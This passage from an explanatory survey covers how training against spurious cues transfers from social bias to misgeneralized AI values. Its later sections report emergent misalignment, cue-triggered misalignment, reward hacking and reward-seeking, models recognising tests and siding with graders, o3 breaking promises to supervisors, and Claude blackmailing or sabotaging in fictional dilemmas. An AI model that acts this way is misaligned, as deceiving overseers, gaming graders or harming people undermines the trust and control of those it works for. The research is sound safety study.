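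Wang and colleagues' results agree with Demir and colleagues' main figures, which come from prompts that state the group outright. On such prompts, reinforcement learning with Wang and colleagues' ordinary reward model raised the effect of gender from 0.003 to 0.032 and that of race from 0.002 to 0.016. Their overall discrimination score still fell, from 0.171 to 0.121, because of cases where a name implied the group.

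### Matching rewards across a pair

Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The simplest, *response matching*, penalizes differences between the probabilities the model assigns to each next word under the two prompts. The second scores each response under both prompts and averages the results, but this doesn't penalize a gap between the scores, so a response that scores 10 and 2 gets more credit than one that scores 5 and 5. The third compares the average scores under the two prompts, but a reward model's scores under different prompts may not be on the same scale.

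The fourth remedy solves the problem of scale by judging both sets of responses under one prompt. Let x and x′ be the "female" and "male" prompts, y and y′ the responses to them, and τ a program that swaps gendered words. Training reduces

½ · (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ · (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

The first term compares the average score of responses written for a woman with that of responses written for a man after "he" is changed to "she". If Skywork adds a constant to every score under the "female" prompt, both averages shift equally and their difference stays the same. A word-swapping program can't handle names or subtler hints of a person's group, so the method covers only explicit descriptions.

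This remedy scored highest on open-ended responses, with little loss of helpfulness. All four remedies slowed the growth of the bias, but the resulting models were still more sensitive to race and gender than the original model.

The experiment also showed that the usual tests can miss bias that appears in open-ended answers. Response matching did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but much worse on open ones. When someone asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model described the job in general terms, but for a female executive it described a job centred on gender inclusion. Scores on BBQ, a popular multiple-choice test of stereotyping, hardly differed between the methods, and even the model with no remedy scored as less biased than the starting model.

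The marks for open answers are noisy, since the three judges agreed only modestly after correcting for chance (0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). Averaging over many responses reduces that noise, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all three judges share.

### When the answer should change

Because some correct answers depend on a person's group, Demir and colleagues gave each of their 2,582 pairs one of three labels:

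| Label | What a good response does | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Gives both groups the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Uses the group, because the right answer depends on it | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | May use the group or ignore it | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

About a third of the pairs are not invariant, whereas nearly all would be invariant for most innocuous cues. For example, a developer can penalize the effect of the background in every photograph of a bird, because no correct answer depends on it. But race and gender can change the correct answer, since people ask questions about them and they affect matters such as health risks.

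Some innocuous cues in text need similar labels, because a long answer is appropriate when a user asks for a detailed report, and agreement is appropriate when the user is right. The request usually shows how long an answer should be, and the facts show whether the user is right, but whether advice about a blind date should differ for men and women is more a matter of opinion. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on contestable values, and plan to release the prompts without the rules for judging them.

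They also trained models on a mixture that included dependent pairs, applying the remedies only to invariant ones. The quality of open-ended dependent responses stayed close to that of the starting model, whereas it fell under ordinary training. However, the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions grew as much as it did without a remedy, and the fourth remedy led to lower difference awareness than ordinary training did.

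### Penalties that move a bias

Reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another, as when the classifier of nurses and mechanics switched from gender to the setting. Lamparth and colleagues found that this can happen with reward models. They trained a small Llama model and subtracted a penalty for length from each score:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

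As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Stated confidence probably rose because caveats make a response longer and reward models tend to score confident answers more highly, so leaving caveats out improves the score in both ways.

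A penalty on length could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But flattery didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably show whether a penalty removed a bias, moved it to another cue or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The proof constructs cases in which the same reward model test results lead to different outcomes, depending on which language model the developer trains with the reward model. The developer therefore has to train the language model and then measure the cues the penalty didn't target. None of the 30 published works Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported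 enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved.

Training a model against one social bias can also affect others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that training three language models against gender bias improved their overall fairness scores but had noticeable side effects on other attributes. Wang and colleagues tested each of their models only for the bias it was trained against, so their results can't show whether the penalty on length affected discrimination or the penalty on discrimination affected length.

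### Training against one cue and testing others

The side effects can also be good. *Consistency training* teaches a model to answer a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) collected GPT-3.5's reasoning on ordinary questions. They then added a remark suggesting a random answer to each question and trained the model to give its original reasoning anyway, which requires no correct labels.

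They tested the model on that cue and eight others. The table shows some of the results. For most cues, the figures are how many percentage points more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the figures are how often the model changed its answer. The control model had extra training on its own answers to unbiased prompts.

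| Cue | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Prompt contains a flawed argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training against flattery therefore reduced several unrelated biases, including one towards black squares. The average gain was 16 points, but only 11 when compared with the control, which is the fair comparison. Bias from the order of the options hardly fell, and Chua and colleagues suggest this is because there is no misleading text for the model to ignore. Bias based on a writer's dialect might be hard to reduce for the same reason, since dialect runs through the whole prompt. None of the nine cues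 was demographic, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit extends to social bias.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that works on the model's internal activations h. It minimizes

average over layers and positions of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(prompt without cue)‖²

where h₀ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the text that the two prompts share at the end. Both methods made Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to accept a user's wrong answer, by similar amounts and without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Irpan and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of suggestion, so this result doesn't bear on transfer between cues.

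Both methods also need a version of the prompt without the cue, on which the model already behaves well. A developer can easily delete a user's opinion, but Demir and colleagues point out that a neutral version doesn't always exist for demographic information. They add that requiring too close a match to the neutral response penalizes harmless differences such as names and pronouns.

Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, tested transfer between cues about people. Language models rated teaching from transcripts of US mathematics lessons, and the prompt sometimes added a fact about the teacher or the person asking. The transcript stayed the same, so the rating should have too. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rating rose by up to 1.48 points on a seven-point scale when the prompt gave the teacher a better formal education.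 GPT-5's rating was up to 2.82 points higher when the prompt said the user had given a high rating rather than a low one.

They then trained four small models to prefer the reasoning each model had produced without the added fact over the reasoning it had produced with it. With DPO alone, five of eight runs ended with a model that gave every transcript the same rating. Adding a second loss that rewards agreement with expert ratings prevented this.

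The training used only statements about the teacher's experience. The table shows how far each kind of fact moved the rating for instructional support, ignoring the direction and averaging over the four models:

| Added fact | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Experience (used in training) | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Formal education | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Certification | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| The user's own rating | 1.50 | 1.41 |
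| The user's role (teacher or coach) | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Race and gender | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The benefit carried over to education and certification, which also suggest competence, but hardly at all to flattery. Nam and Demszky conclude that it didn't carry over well to race and gender either. Their figures are more encouraging, since the race and gender effect shrank in three of the four models and grew only in Qwen 7B, from 0.11 to 0.24 points. They compared only one pair of descriptions, a white woman and a Black man, and before training all four models had rated the white woman lower.

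The trained models' ratings also remained only weakly correlated with the experts' (0.16 to 0.23), so they may be stable partly because they respond too little to the lesson itself. A developer who wanted to protect teachers from racial bias could reasonably start with this kind of training, but would still have to test every model directly for it.

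## What carries over to misgeneralized values

A model can learn the wrong goal, just as it can learn the wrong cue. *Value-relevant misgeneralization* happens when a model learns a goal or disposition that fits its training data but differs from the intended one in new situations.

In the classic example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

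An agent that fell into the first pit would have lost its ability to play. This one kept its ability and used it for something else, which is why Langosco and colleagues call the failure *goal misgeneralization*. Let τ be the agent's behaviour in the new environment, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward there and, on average,

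p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ), where p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing reward R would behave this way, η(R) is how plausible R is before we see the behaviour, and p_device(τ) is the probability that a system with no goal would behave the same way. In other words, the agent seems to pursue a goal, but it is the wrong one.

The comparison with the bird classifier is close, except in one row:

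| | Bird classifier | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Look at the bird | Get the coin |
| Learned rule | Rely partly on the background | Run to the right |
| Training examples where background or position misleads | 5% | None |
| Test that reveals the problem | A gull in a forest | A coin in the middle of the level |

In another of their games, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so you can call this a mistake only if you know which the developer intended.

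These examples suggest an argument for expecting fixes to carry over from shortcuts to values:

1. The training data fit several rules.
2. The learner favours one of them for reasons that have nothing to do with the developer's intentions, such as how simple it is.
3. A tool that changes which rule the learner favours should therefore work whether the rule concerns water, gender or a goal.

The first two steps look sound. The third is weaker, because most tools need more than a shared mechanism. For instance, group DRO needs some examples where the cue misleads, and concept erasure needs someone to name the concept.

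The formal framework carries over easily. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies Sagawa and colleagues' definition of groups to agents that choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. In training, an irrelevant formatting cue accompanied the factual questions, which usually called for a search. When the cue appeared in a maths problem, the agent searched the web instead of running code. But choosing the wrong tool is very different from having bad values, so the better evidence comes from methods that researchers have tried on both kinds of problem.

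### Bad code and bad character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is "misaligned" when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain it as a spurious correlation. A language model wrote the training examples under instructions to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore combined a task (writing vulnerable code) with a malicious persona. If a model's response y to a prompt x is an average over the personas p that it might adopt,

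P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

then fine-tuning can raise the weight of the malicious persona on every prompt. Suppose this persona gives harmful answers to half of all medical questions. Raising its weight from zero to 40% would make 20% of the model's medical answers harmful, although no training example mentioned medicine.

Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that users asked for it for legitimate reasons, such as teaching. The broad misalignment did not appear in their tests, so the code can't have been the whole cause. The misalignment seems to have also depended on what the code implied about its author.

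### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025 and applied it both to multiple-choice tasks with gender and other spurious cues and to emergent misalignment. CAFT applies concept erasure throughout fine-tuning, so the model can't learn to improve its answers by relying on an unwanted concept. Like SHIFT, it needs someone to say which concepts are unwanted.

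Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give CAFT's results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. Two versions of CAFT reduced this to 0.5% and 2.4%. The model also learned its task less well. It wrote vulnerable code 93.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 84.8% and 87.3% with CAFT. (Writing vulnerable code is a strange thing to preserve, but here it stands in for any skill that a developer wants to teach.)

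CAFT is fairly direct support for the third step of the argument, at least where someone can identify the concept. Emergent misalignment was a surprise, though, and a developer can't subtract a concept that nobody has thought of. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore developed a method, GRASP, that finds the direction without labels:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how much each weight matrix changed.
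2. Find the strongest single direction in each change, given by two vectors u and v of length 1. A persona should push the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many ways, so this direction should mostly reflect the persona.
3. Start again from the original model, and remove that direction from every gradient g during training:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term in angle brackets measures how much of g lies along the direction. The original model keeps what it had already learned about the concept, but training can't make it rely on the concept more.

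| Training data | What the researchers measured | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Right-leaning financial advice from Reddit | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |

The original model leaned right in 33.6% of the political answers, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. GRASP therefore reduced both misalignment and a political slant, but a slant in opinions isn't the same as treating a group of people worse. After the financial fine-tuning, both versions also gave less substantive financial advice than the original model.

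The proof behind GRASP also assumes that the persona changes the weights much more than the task does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where this was plausible, but if the assumption fails, the strongest direction could be part of the task. They suggest that developers inspect the direction and judge whether it is worth removing.

When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead removed a direction based on labelled answers, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two. They think the model had learned to represent the persona along other directions. Gonen and Goldberg found something similar in word embeddings, where gender information remained after attempts to remove it.

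### Asking for the bad behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts instead of the model's representations. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains on the unchanged answers, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups published the idea in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later used capitals fairly often but almost never used Spanish. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals more than the Spanish.

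They argue that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves less to learn. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% of the time with it. The loss on a Spanish answer is −log(0.01), or 4.6, without the instruction and −log(0.99), or 0.01, with it. Training with the instruction therefore barely pushes the model towards speaking Spanish in general.

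To test this, they taught a smaller model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on this association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on an innocuous correlation. In their training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and other reviews had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the pattern. Telling the model that reviews about ambiance have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

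The same method reduced three unwanted dispositions: writing code that passes only the visible test, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and writing toxic replies. These results are good evidence that one fix can work on both an innocuous cue and a disposition. Wichers and colleagues did not test the method on bias against a social group.

A prompt's wording can matter a great deal. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the effect much smaller. Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the original model didn't follow the instructions, so the researchers couldn't use this rule to choose a prompt.

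Tan and colleagues also used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as an inoculation against emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misalignment from three datasets, even though one contained only unusual tastes in art, music and literature. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a similar result by MacDiarmid and colleagues in a company's own reinforcement learning. Telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable prevented broader misalignment, though it still learned to hack.

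### Misalignment that returns with a cue

These successes look less complete when the test resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned, even though the questions had nothing to do with code.

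Inoculation had a similar weakness. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, ordinary training led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in a particular format. Inoculation usually brought this close to zero, but using the inoculation prompt again raised it to almost 100%. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with a variant that uses an invented word, where negating the prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour.

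Dubiński and colleagues found that training on the model's own outputs, or including written reasoning, generally reduced the problem without eliminating it. Inoculation may still be worth using, since it often removes misalignment when no cue is present. But a developer who tested only without cues would overestimate how well it had worked.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) treat this leftover misalignment as a spurious correlation and apply the standard remedy. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 5,400 pieces of bad advice about security, law or medicine, mixed with 1,080 ordinary requests with good answers. Here, a user who describes a security problem always gets bad advice, so the situation becomes a cue for bad behaviour. The missing examples, in which the same situation gets a good answer, correspond to the landbirds on water in Waterbirds.

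Mai and Kaczér make such examples by copying opening sentences from random training prompts and attaching them to ordinary requests, while keeping the good answers. Nobody has to name the topic or identify the bad advice. To test the models, they asked unrelated questions after a sentence about the user's situation in the training domain. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned:

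| Good examples added | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| 1,080 ordinary requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| 540 requests, each used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| 540 requests, plus copies with everyday situations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| 540 requests, plus copies with situations from the training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

This is the clearest case of a remedy for shortcuts working on misaligned behaviour. The comparison rows show why it worked: repeating good examples did nothing, adding a situation to the copies made a large difference, and using a situation from the right domain made a larger one. But the experiment covers one small model, and the remedy can remove only cues that appear in the training prompts.

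The fix also didn't stop the model from giving bad advice on the training topic. When users asked for such advice, over 90% of its coherent answers were still misaligned. Mai and Kaczér intended this because they wanted a method that doesn't interfere with what the fine-tuning teaches. Breaking a spurious correlation stops a model from applying a bad lesson where it doesn't belong, but it can't correct the lesson itself. Label bias limits group robustness methods in the same way.

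Training examples that are all appropriate in their own context can also produce misaligned models. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports this effect in Qwen and Llama models. Their misalignment on questions of gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% after training, because they applied behaviour from one context in another where it was wrong. Checking each training example for bias would not have prevented this.

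### No exceptions to learn from

In every level the CoinRun agent trained on, running right led to the coin, so running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward. Group DRO and Just Train Twice would therefore have had no rare group of levels to give more weight to.

When the developer can add exceptions, a few may be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more often when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level taught an agent to find them anywhere. But results varied between games. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

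*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a method for cases where the developer doesn't know the wrong goal or which levels would reveal it. The method still assumes that training can include such levels and that their rewards are correct. The paper notes that research on spurious correlations makes the same assumption about rewards. Both conditions are easy to meet in a game but harder to meet when the developer can't create or judge the situation that matters, such as a task where nobody can tell whether the model's work is good.

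### When the wrong rule predicts the reward

Language models learn from automated graders that score their answers, so a model could learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. Adding exceptions may not help at all with this kind of goal, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls *reward-seeking*. The paper introduces the idea by citing the CoinRun agent and Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier as systems that produced the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

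When the grader and the developers agree about an answer, a model that follows either one earns the same reward. When they disagree, a model that follows the grader earns more. Extra training cases therefore can't penalize reward-seeking as long as the model predicts the grader correctly. The hiring model had the same advantage when it copied a biased employer, because the employer's decisions were also the labels. The reward can't rule out a reward-seeker, though training won't necessarily produce one.

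Testing for a misgeneralized value is also harder than testing for a shortcut, because some language models, unlike a bird classifier, can recognize that they are being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model recognized a conflict between users and a grader as a test and sided with the users because it expected the graders to reward that.

They therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task by any means and the company's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents never describe how a model behaves, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it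 won't use a certain tool, and can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

They tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
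| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly followed the grader in both conditions. Its honesty in the second condition is therefore not very reassuring, since it usually broke its promise when the documents said that the grader favored something else. This comparison works like the paired résumés, except that the researchers changed what the model had learned about its grader instead of a detail in the prompt.

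The method showed a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Training that should increase reward-seeking also increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style. The shift was 86 percentage points in an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, compared with 33 in the original model. In another company's model, the same kind of training raised it only from 2 to 15 points.

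The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run of one older model, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model might mean only that the documents didn't work. More capable models might also detect the implanted information, which would invalidate the test.

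### Fixing the test instead of the model

Even without a model that recognizes tests, training can improve a score without fixing the underlying problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved:

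| Training data | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

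Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the test becomes less able to reveal a problem that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways.

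Debiasing can fail in the same way. Gonen and Goldberg studied edited word embeddings, and Nam and Demszky trained models to rate teachers. Both the embeddings and the models improved on the targeted bias, but the remaining bias showed up only on a different test.

The advice data did better, matching the best result on the dilemmas with far less text, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. It also led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. Changing the setting wasn't enough by itself. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the dilemmas was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the quality of the answers, including the reasons they gave.
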